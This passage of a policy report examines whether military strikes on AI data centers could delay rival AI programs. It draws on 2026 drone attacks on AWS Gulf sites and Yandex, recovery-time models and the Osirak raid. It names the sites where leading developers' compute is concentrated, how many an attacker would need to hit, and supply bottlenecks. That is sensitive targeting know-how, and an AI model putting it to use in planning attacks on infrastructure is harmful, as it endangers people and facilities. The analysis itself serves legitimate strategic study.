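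Like the customers who recovered, an AI developer could keep copies of its model weights in several places, but it would also need enough chips to continue training. AWS could direct its customers to other regions because the UAE and Bahrain are only two of its 39, and it plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. A developer that lost its largest training site might not find another that large available. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is.

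### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

By late September 2026, Russia was repeatedly attacking Ukrainian data centers and calling this a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. In October, Ukraine sent drones against Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine, a large cloud business, and taxi, food delivery, payment and map services. Ukraine called its strikes a response to the Russian ones.

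Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers in four days. According to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), they started a fire at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, on 8 October that stopped all work there but hurt nobody. They hit the Kaluga data center the next day and one in the Vladimir region on 11 October. The Vladimir site shut down completely and the Kaluga site lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). In the following days, Ukraine also struck an unfinished Sberbank data center.

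The attacks badly disrupted daily life across Russia, according to Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026). People could not call a taxi, pay for things, order food or check their email. Banks, shops, online marketplaces and news sites also failed because they stored their data with Yandex. RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* reports that the disruption spread to other countries where Yandex operates.

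Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data center by regularly holding drills in which it shut one down and moved the work to the other five. It had no such plan for losing two completely and a third in part, and its cloud service went into emergency mode after the strike on Vladimir. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at the Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity, which he called "a very bad sign". Meduza added that any further strike would make the crisis worse. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors.

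In both wars, the owner could have coped with losing one site but not with losing several in quick succession. If AI developers build in as much redundancy as cloud companies do, a limited kinetic strike may achieve very little.

### How Yandex recovered

Early reports suggested that repairs would be slow because replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. That estimate came from an industry source quoted by the newspaper Kommersant and cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Companies in the market also expected server and cloud service prices to rise because capacity was short and protecting sites against further attacks would cost money.

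The services came back sooner than that. On 29 October, Yandex announced that it had restored "key features" for users and businesses and was still working on the rest. The same day it withdrew its financial forecast for 2026, as The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports. On 10 November, a month after the last strike, it said it had restored access to about 97 percent of cloud customers' affected data. The rest was permanently lost, which Yandex blamed on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had not kept backups. It said that customers with automated backups had lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). By 2 December it had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its storage service, as the Russian business daily Vedomosti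 reported in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

These figures measure access to stored data. Yandex could restore that access without rebuilding everything it had lost, because it still had three undamaged data centers and part of a fourth. The number of chips that can run matters much more for an AI project, and Yandex has published far less about that.

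Yandex also now turns on automatic backups by default and is spreading its cloud computing over new, independent sites in several Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). So the strikes pushed Yandex toward a layout that will be harder to disable. An AI developer that survived a maiming attack would have strong reason to do the same.

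### Did Russia lose its AI supercomputers?

Two of the three sites, Sasovo and Vladimir, also housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train its language models. Sasovo had Chervonenkis, Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer, and Lyapunov, which ranks third, while Vladimir had Galushkin. All three run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace. The Yandex strikes are therefore the closest thing so far to a military attack on a national AI program, even if that was not their purpose.

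At first the damage looked severe. Four computing specialists told the science publication T-invariant that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered badly. Meduza republished the article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The specialists worried more about smoke than flames. Yandex cools its servers with filtered outside air, so the fans may have drawn soot into the machines. Soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits when it settles between the contacts on a circuit board, and other combustion products corrode the metal. According to the article, cleaning could take months and replacing ruined chips could take years. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected the strikes to set back Russian AI.

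Yandex contradicted this on 26 October. It said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, where they would resume training language models once they were running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) also reports that Yandex was setting them up at new computing sites.

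Yandex has obvious reasons to play down the damage, both to reassure investors and to deny Ukraine a success. But the specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling system and had not inspected the machines. Yandex also says its supercomputers will soon be training models again, and it would find it hard to keep up a lie about all three for long. The claim that Russia lost the three supercomputers is therefore doubtful and may well be false, though all three were out of service for more than two weeks.

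If Yandex is telling the truth, the chips survived attacks that shut down the buildings, and the company removed them within 18 days. Because the chips are the most valuable things in a data center and can be moved, a strike would cause a long delay only if it destroyed them or left the owner with nowhere to plug them in. Finding another site for three older supercomputers is much easier than finding one for hundreds of thousands of chips that need a gigawatt of power.

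The dispute also shows how hard it would be to tell whether a maiming attack had worked. Outside experts and the owner gave opposite accounts less than two weeks apart. A government that bombed a rival's AI project would face the same problem with much more at stake. Satellite photographs would show damage to the roof but not to the circuit boards inside, and the rival might exaggerate the damage to avoid a second strike or hide it to avoid looking weak.

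Even a complete loss would have had little effect on the most advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expected minimal impact on the global AI race and cited a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

### What the attacks did to plans for the Gulf

The Gulf has more to lose because governments and companies there want to host AI at the largest scale. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, the giant campus that OpenAI and its partners plan to use. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connecting them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

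Reuters reported on 11 September, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE government was revising its plan for the campus after the Iranian attacks. The government is also considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The Council on Foreign Relations says that insuring data centers in the region has become more expensive, and it expects the Gulf to remain risky for them long after the war. Cloud companies can't reasonably promise customers that the disruption will not recur.

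Investors have not abandoned the region, however. AWS says it remains committed to its customers in Bahrain and the UAE. When Christian wrote in April, cloud companies still planned three more Middle Eastern regions, two in Saudi Arabia and one in Israel. Those plans may predate the war, so they are weak evidence that it did not deter investment. Christian expects customers to weigh the danger of attack alongside speed, price and the law when they choose where to put their data, and to pay for copies in more than one region.

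The revision of the Stargate plan was the closest that events in 2026 came to the effect MAIM's supporters hope for. Iran attacked some data centers and threatened others, and the UAE then reconsidered its plans for one of the world's most ambitious AI sites. But Iran was trying to punish the United States and its partners and showed no sign of wanting to slow down AI. The UAE, for its part, is considering how to build more safely and does not seem to be deciding whether to build at all. One option is to bury the site, which is the kind of hardening that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rule out by agreement. If threats lead states to move chips underground, or to a country outside the range of Iranian drones, total computing power may stay much the same.

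### How far these attacks resemble a maiming attack

The attacks are a fairly good guide to the physical damage that strikes on AI data centers would cause. Cheap drones disabled large data centers, some for more than six months, and fire, water and lost power added to the damage. A state with better weapons could presumably do at least as much damage to an unprotected AI data center, which has the same kinds of weak points and more expensive equipment.

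The political lesson applies much less to MAIM. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centers, so none of them had to decide whether a data center was worth starting a war over. A government considering a maiming attack in peacetime would have to make that decision. The sites in the Gulf belonged to an American company but were in smaller states, and nobody attacked a data center in the United States or China. Ukraine did strike inside Russia, which has nuclear weapons, but only after the two countries had been bombing each other for years.

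The attackers' aims also differed from those described in MAIM. Most of the damage fell on cloud services, and the attackers explained the strikes by citing the enemy's military or earlier strikes on their own side. No one demanded that the victim stop training a model or let in inspectors, and none of the struck sites housed a frontier AI project that its owner could have abandoned. We therefore can't tell from these attacks how a government would respond to an ultimatum about superintelligence.

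The 2026 attacks offer one discouraging piece of evidence about deterrence through shared vulnerability. Russia attacked Ukraine's data centers even though its own were within reach of Ukrainian drones, and three of Russia's turned out to be very easy to disable. Russia may have underestimated Ukraine, or it may have thought the gains were worth the risk in a war where both sides were already hitting power stations and refineries. MAIM assumes a calmer setting and much higher stakes, which might make leaders more careful.

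War also lets an attacker strike again. Ukraine followed its three strikes on Yandex with one on Sberbank, and Iran has threatened to resume its attacks if the fighting resumes. Rebuilding in the same place is less attractive when the owner fears the replacement will be hit too. A state that made a single limited strike on a rival's AI project, then stopped to avoid a wider war, would give the rival time to repair the site or move its chips elsewhere.

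## How long would a strike delay an AI project?

A strike on a data center destroys chips, buildings and electrical equipment and stops whatever the chips were doing, but most of what the developer has learned survives. The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how much computing power the attacker destroys, how fast the developer can get new chips, and whether it has somewhere with enough electricity to run them.

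### What survives

An interrupted training run is a fairly small loss, because large runs often break down anyway. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the networks that link AI chips, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link fails on average once in five years. At that rate, some link in the cluster fails roughly every 26 minutes, and a single failure can halt the whole run.

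Developers save checkpoints, which are complete records of a training run's state. When chips fail, engineers usually replace them with spares and reload the last checkpoint (*MeCeFO*, 2025). A missile causes a much larger failure, but the remedy is the same. If a recent checkpoint exists at another site, the developer loses only the work done since it was saved, probably hours or days out of a run that may last months.

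The copy has to be at another site, as some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes extra records for each weight, but a data center can still easily send it elsewhere.

The project's researchers would survive a strike unless the attacker also targeted them, since they rarely work in the halls that hold the chips. They would still know how they trained the last model, so a second attempt should go faster than the first. A strike on American data centers would also leave untouched the factories that make the best AI chips, most of which are in Taiwan.

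Losing chips would be more serious during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do the research, because a developer that lost half its chips could run only half as many AI researchers. Each lost month would also matter more. If the recursion sped research up tenfold, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, losing one month would mean losing ten months of progress at today's speed.

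### How long rebuilding takes

Data centers can be built very quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it fitted its Colossus 1 data center into a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, after others had told it to expect 24 months (quoted in a report by the investment firm BOND). xAI aimed to bring the successor, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt within 12 months, the fastest schedule among the five gigawatt sites that Quartz (2026) expected to open this year.

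According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Giga Energy says conventional construction takes 18 to 36 months, but it is a supplier with an interest in making conventional methods look slow.

xAI used an existing building, and a developer that lost a site would probably look for one too. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that Meta has even put chips in large tents in Ohio. If the shell of the old building survived, the developer might be able to refit it. For new buildings, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operation, which covers the interior work, the racks of chips and the network. Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf have already taken longer than that.

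Installing the chips takes less time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to put a delivery into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

Electrical equipment takes the longest to replace. Large data centers need power transformers, which lower the voltage of electricity from the grid. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that the average wait for these was 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives waits of 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and cuts off the current. By May 2026, the wait for high-capacity transformers had reached up to four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026).

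A developer that wanted its own power plant could wait longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* says that gas turbines are backlogged into the early 2030s and that new transmission lines take about a decade.

The time needed to get power therefore determines how fast a developer can build if it starts from nothing and waits its turn, but a government that thought its survival was at stake would not wait. It could take transformers from less important projects. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes an April 2026 presidential determination that grid infrastructure and its supply chains are essential to national defense. Less than three months later, New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, but an attack on American soil would probably end such resistance quickly.

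The victim could also install replacement chips in data centers already being built elsewhere. More than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity was under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States, according to BloombergNEF analyst Arnold (2026). Many of these buildings will never hold AI chips, but those nearing completion should already have most of their electrical equipment. Using them would displace whoever had reserved the space.

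### A worked example

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months, so nine months is a reasonable doubling time (T) for both quarterly sales and total capacity.

Suppose a strike destroys a fraction f of a country's compute, and count the compute before the strike as 1. Without the strike, the country would have had 2^(t/T) after t months, so new chips would have added 2^(t/T) − 1. If the strike does not affect those deliveries, the country has what survived plus what arrived:

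(1 − f) + (2^(t/T) − 1) = 2^(t/T) − f

This equals 1 again when 2^(t/T) = 1 + f, which happens after T·log2(1 + f) months. A country that lost half its compute would regain its old level in 5.3 months. A country that lost all of it would need nine months, because at this rate of growth, nine months of deliveries equal all the compute installed before them.

Growth might instead depend on how much compute survives, because developers pay for new chips partly with revenue from their existing ones, and investors may not want to finance rebuilding after a strike. In that case the surviving compute, 1 − f, doubles every nine months (T), and the country returns to its pre-strike level after T·log2(1/(1 − f)) months.

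A shortage of buildings or power can lengthen the delay, by an amount that depends on whether chip deliveries continue. Suppose the country can't switch on any new chips for 12 months. If factories keep making chips and buyers store them, the delay is 12 months or the time given by the first formula, whichever is longer. If deliveries also stop for those 12 months and then resume where they left off, the delay is the time given by the first formula plus 12 months.

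| Share of compute destroyed | New supply unaffected | Growth depends on what is left | 12-month wait, chips stored | 12-month wait, deliveries stop too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.4 months | 12 months | 13.2 months |
| 50% | 5.3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 17.3 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 20.3 months |

The wait for power can affect the delay more than the size of the strike does. If all new chips had to wait 128 weeks for transformers, even a strike that destroyed a tenth of the country's compute would cause a delay of about 30 months. This is unlikely, because a strike on a few sites would not delay the others under construction. A delay close to that long would require an attack on the whole power system or on dozens of unfinished sites.

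The calculation assumes that the country's compute grows at the global rate, that any chip can replace any other, that nobody retires old chips, and that the country doesn't respond to the strike by buying more. A leading developer's compute may grow faster. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that rate, compute doubles every six months, and the delays would be a third shorter in the two columns without a wait. If growth slows, those delays lengthen in proportion to the doubling time. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown but no statistically significant one.

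A country that regains its old level of compute can still be behind its original schedule. Without the strike, the country that lost half its compute would have had four times its original amount after eighteen months. If new supply is unaffected, it has 3.5 times the original amount by then, which leaves it less than two months behind. If growth depends on the compute it has left, it stays nine months behind permanently. A permanent gap would be far more useful than a temporary one to a state that wants to catch up with its rival.

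Delaney sets six months as the minimum delay, measured here as the time compute takes to return to its level before the strike. Assuming new chips don't have to wait for buildings or power, an attacker would have to destroy 59 percent of the country's compute to cause that delay if new supply is unaffected, or 37 percent if growth depends on the compute that is left. The delay to AI itself could be shorter than the delay to compute, since researchers could use the time to improve their methods on their remaining chips.

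### How many sites an attacker would have to hit

A single developer's compute can be very concentrated. Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, had about 615,000 H100 equivalents, with about 550,000 of them in the two Colossus data centers in Memphis.

Anthropic had about 1.19 million at that time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) places about 470,000 of them in New Carlisle, Indiana. About 200,000 more were at an Amazon site in Mississippi that probably only Anthropic uses. By these estimates, two sites held almost 90 percent of xAI's compute, and two others held a little over half of Anthropic's.

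OpenAI had the most computing power, about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and rented it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The number of sites involved is harder to determine. One site, in Abilene, Texas, has since grown to about a million H100 equivalents.

Developers' computing arrangements change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so an attack on these Memphis data centers would now hurt two competing developers. But Anthropic would still have the chips it rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave.

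A developer could thus lose most of its compute in an attack on two or three sites, but it might soon find more. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and the rest for research and training. A developer with a similar split could suspend some services and use those chips for training, though it would lose revenue. Much of the compute for research and training goes to experiments, which the developer could also postpone to free up chips for its main training run.

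Other companies have chips that could replace those lost in a strike. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, by Epoch AI's count, so the American government could replace a developer's losses by making arrangements with a few companies. The share not used by the leading developers is shrinking, because OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry as a whole. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so a company that gave up chips after a strike would notice the loss.

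An AI project could still do a lot of training with only one surviving site. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train 23 models a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Current models need much more compute than GPT-4 did. But four sites are now larger than Fairwater Atlanta, which itself has almost two thirds as much compute as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025.

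An attacker that wanted to slow a whole country's AI development would need to hit many more sites. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. Colossus 2 has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest, with 1.246 gigawatts. The five largest, all in the United States, together have about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the total.

In September, Epoch AI's list of 86 sites covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. That suggests the five largest sites hold roughly an eighth of the world's compute and perhaps a sixth of America's. If an attacker destroyed all five, American compute would return to its old level in about two months, whether or not growth depended on how much compute was left. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, replacing them would cost roughly $195 billion, about a quarter of what Arnold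 expects the 14 largest data center companies to invest in 2026.

A two-month delay is very little to gain from bombing five major sites in the United States. An attacker would have to hit dozens of sites in many states to destroy half of the country's AI compute. Strikes on that scale would be well into broader hostilities on the escalation ladder.

China's AI compute may be easier to set back. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. China can't freely buy the best American-designed chips, so it would probably replace its losses more slowly, which would raise T in the calculation. An American strike on China would therefore be more effective than a Chinese strike on the United States, even if both countries had equally good missiles.

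### Training one model at several sites

Distributed training makes a project harder to stop because the developer trains one model at several sites at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines it as training across physically distant pools of compute, with a central entity coordinating the work.

In an ordinary data center, a developer commonly gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a different portion of the data. Each group calculates how to adjust the weights to improve the model's results on its portion. The groups then share and average these adjustments, known as gradients, and every copy makes the same change before the next step begins.

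All this sharing requires very fast connections, because otherwise the chips spend their time waiting for data. *Agora* (2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. Connections between sites in different cities are usually slower still, and signals take longer to arrive.

A developer can limit the damage from a strike by spreading training across many sites, if it pays for enough fiber-optic cable to connect them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by a 4,800-kilometer network and concluded that it was technically feasible. If the sites were equal in size, destroying one would remove about 4 percent of the project's compute, and the others would still have copies of the model. An attacker would have to destroy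 12 sites to remove half the compute.

Another approach is to let each site train its own copy for many steps and share the results only occasionally. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tried this with three supercomputers. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, communication added only 6 percent overhead to training. But the resulting model was worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site.

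Sites dropped out of that experiment four times, and the system kept running without losing or repeating any training data. The model was small, and the sites left because of ordinary scheduling on shared machines. A real attack could also cut the links between the surviving sites. Still, the experiment shows that a training run can continue after losing a whole site, which is what a developer would mainly need after a strike.

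Leading developers already use more than one site for training. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood notes that Google trained its Gemini models across several. Nvidia has added support for communication between data centers to its software, which Lockwood takes as a sign that multi-site training is becoming mainstream. Developers publish few details, so outsiders generally can't tell how many sites a current training run uses or whether it could continue without the largest.

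A project can't disperse its computers indefinitely. Groups that train models on computers connected over the ordinary internet are increasing their scale about twentyfold each year, but Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will match the leading developers' compute this decade. A leading project will still need large sites that are visible to satellites, though an attacker may have to destroy many of them.

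### Why one strike would not be enough

A single strike buys a delay, after which the project continues. To stop it for good, the attacker would have to keep striking.

Suppose the attacker wants to keep a country's compute from rising above its level on the day of the first strike, and destroys half that amount each time. If the strikes don't affect new supply, the country recovers from the first in 5.3 months. It recovers from the second in 3.7 months, because monthly deliveries have grown in the meantime, and from the third in 2.9 months. The attacker would have to strike 11 times in two years. If growth instead depends on how much compute survives, each strike delays the country by nine months, and three strikes are enough for the same two years.

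The calculation leaves out how the victim would adapt to being attacked. After the first strike, it would have good reason to disperse its chips, as Yandex is now doing, and to strengthen its air defenses. Iraq took similar precautions when it continued its nuclear program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The attacker would then need more weapons for each later strike, and the victim would be expecting them. Repeated strikes might also frighten investors and slow the country's growth, though a government at war could pay for the chips itself.

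Attacking the supply of chips would affect the length of the delay more than repeated strikes on data centers, because a country that can't get new chips can't replace the ones it has lost. But to stop an American project this way, a state would have to attack or blockade Taiwan, which would bring a third party into the conflict and cut off chips to much of the world. The chips already installed would also keep working, so a developer with enough of them to run an intelligence recursion could carry on without new deliveries unless the attacker destroyed its data centers too.

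## What did bombing do to earlier weapons programs?

No government has yet bombed an AI project to slow it down. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann reports that states have attacked such programs more than a dozen times since 1941. Advocates of these attacks usually point to Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

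### Iraq's French reactor

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Engineers enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to around 90 percent.

Iraq first pursued nuclear weapons through reactors. According to the political scientist Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq asked France in the mid-1970s for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium, along with a smaller reactor. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have access to the site. But Saddam Hussein, then vice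 president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

Israel spent seven years on diplomacy and covert action before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005). In April 1979, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and damaged the reactor cores meant for Iraq. Israel may also have arranged the murders of three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. Israel tried covert sabotage before force, much as MAIM's escalation ladder suggests, but France and Iraq kept building the reactor.

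Iran was the first to bomb Iraq's Osirak nuclear site. Days after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iranian jets attacked the site on their way home from another raid and did little damage. The CIA judged that they had hit "only secondary buildings", according to FlaglerLive. Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the plant was unsafe, though some French technicians stayed and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

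On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes, before Iraq had started it up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis. The UN Security Council condemned it, as did the United States, which had supplied the aircraft.

### How near was Iraq to a bomb?

Israel's leaders disagreed about how close Iraq was to a bomb. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for one, and wanted to keep looking for a peaceful solution. Prime Minister Menachem Begin acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years, according to *Bombs Won't Solve Iran* (Cirincione, 2005).

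Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make vary greatly. The times in this table are calculated from the estimates that Reiter collects. They are minimums, because the most sophisticated bomb designs need about 5 kilograms and Iraq might have needed more.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
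| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection. The estimates probably differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about how Iraq would make the plutonium. The CIA, for example, thought Iraq could raise output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor core with a blanket of uranium, but would struggle to hide this from the inspectors or the French.

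Detection matters more to the argument than the reactor's capacity. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium in 1980 under the original contract. But France had already decided to switch Iraq to a new fuel enriched to only 7 percent, which was useless as bomb material and less suited to making plutonium.

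Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could have kept inspectors away on a pretext, as it did in 1980, or cited wartime conditions to black out the cameras. Reiter answers that the reactor couldn't run without foreign technicians, and that the amount of fuel it needed would have exposed the scheme. Imad Khadduri, one of Iraq's nuclear scientists, wrote that even expelling the foreigners wouldn't have worked, because Iraq had too little fresh fuel.

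Iraq may not have planned to make its nuclear weapon at Osirak, the reactor Israel bombed. Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) concludes from newer evidence that Iraq wanted the reactor for training, to gain the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better one that was not subject to inspections.

### Did the raid buy time?

Ford credits the raid with delaying an Iraqi nuclear threat by at least five to ten years. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best available, argues that it kept Iraq from making a bomb with plutonium, because France then declined to rebuild the reactor, and that Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which raised supply and engineering problems it couldn't overcome. As a result, Iraq had no bomb when an American-led coalition attacked it in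 1991.

Reiter thinks there was little progress to delay, because inspectors would have caught any diversion and France would have stopped supplying fuel. He adds that in 1991 Iraq still hadn't solved problems common to both kinds of bomb, such as designing the explosive lenses that compress the core. So it probably would not have had a weapon by then even if Israel hadn't bombed the reactor.

He also argues that the raid made Saddam try harder. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Iraq stayed in the treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, disguise them, and block heat that reconnaissance might detect.

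By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a first bomb in 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997.

The figures most often quoted for the program's growth are less reliable. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers come at least partly from a 2003 CNN interview with Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker*. Hamza's estimates also vary between sources. In 2000 he told a Washington audience that the staff grew from about 500 to 7,000, and HNN's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, an excerpt from Ford's study, gives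 his estimate as 12,000 within six years.

Hamza's reliability is also in doubt. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected, called him a "professional liar", and Albright, who once wrote an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate his experiences. The Modern War Institute describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money, which is smaller than either of Reiter's ratios. The program clearly grew a lot, but the size of the increase is unknown.

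The claim that the raid started Iraq's bomb program has better support. Lewis (2005) notes in *Osirak Revisited* that Iraqi scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days after the attack. But they had a reason to present it as a response to Israeli aggression, and Saddam's 1975 remark suggests that he wanted a bomb well before then. Reiter writes that Khadduri probably overstates the claim by saying the weapons program began only after the raid.

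Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. In a passage quoted by iranians.global, she calls Iraq's earlier pursuit of a bomb "both directionless and disorganized". The new program was grossly inefficient, but after ten years Iraq was close to having a weapon.

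The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. If it could have fooled the inspectors, it might have had enough plutonium for a bomb by the mid-1980s, and the raid gained Israel several years. If it couldn't, the raid destroyed a reactor that wouldn't have led to a bomb and pushed Iraq into a secret program that nobody was inspecting. The technical evidence favors the second view. Reiter admits that frustration with inspections might eventually have driven Iraq to secret work anyway, though probably later.

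The raid's reputation is also partly due to luck. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war that followed interrupted the secret program before it produced a bomb. According to Cirincione, Israel did not know about that program for most of the 1980s. Even 43 days of coalition bombing did not destroy the program, and UN teams had to dismantle the equipment on the ground.

### What happened in other cases

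*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarizes their research on all attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941, including Osirak, and all known cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. To find out whether bombing delays a program, they examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and compared those made in peacetime with those made during wars.

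The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its nuclear research, but set production back by only a few months. In 1991, the United States failed to bomb some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know they existed.

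The more encouraging result for peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two true peacetime strikes in the period, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and scholars still disagree about how the 1981 attack affected Iraq's weapons program.

Both targets had concentrated their nuclear work at one main site and relied heavily on foreign help. An attack could therefore do lasting damage by scaring off suppliers, as it did with France. Both strikes also came well before the target was close to building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps see a paradox in that early strikes are the most likely to work but the hardest to justify under international law.

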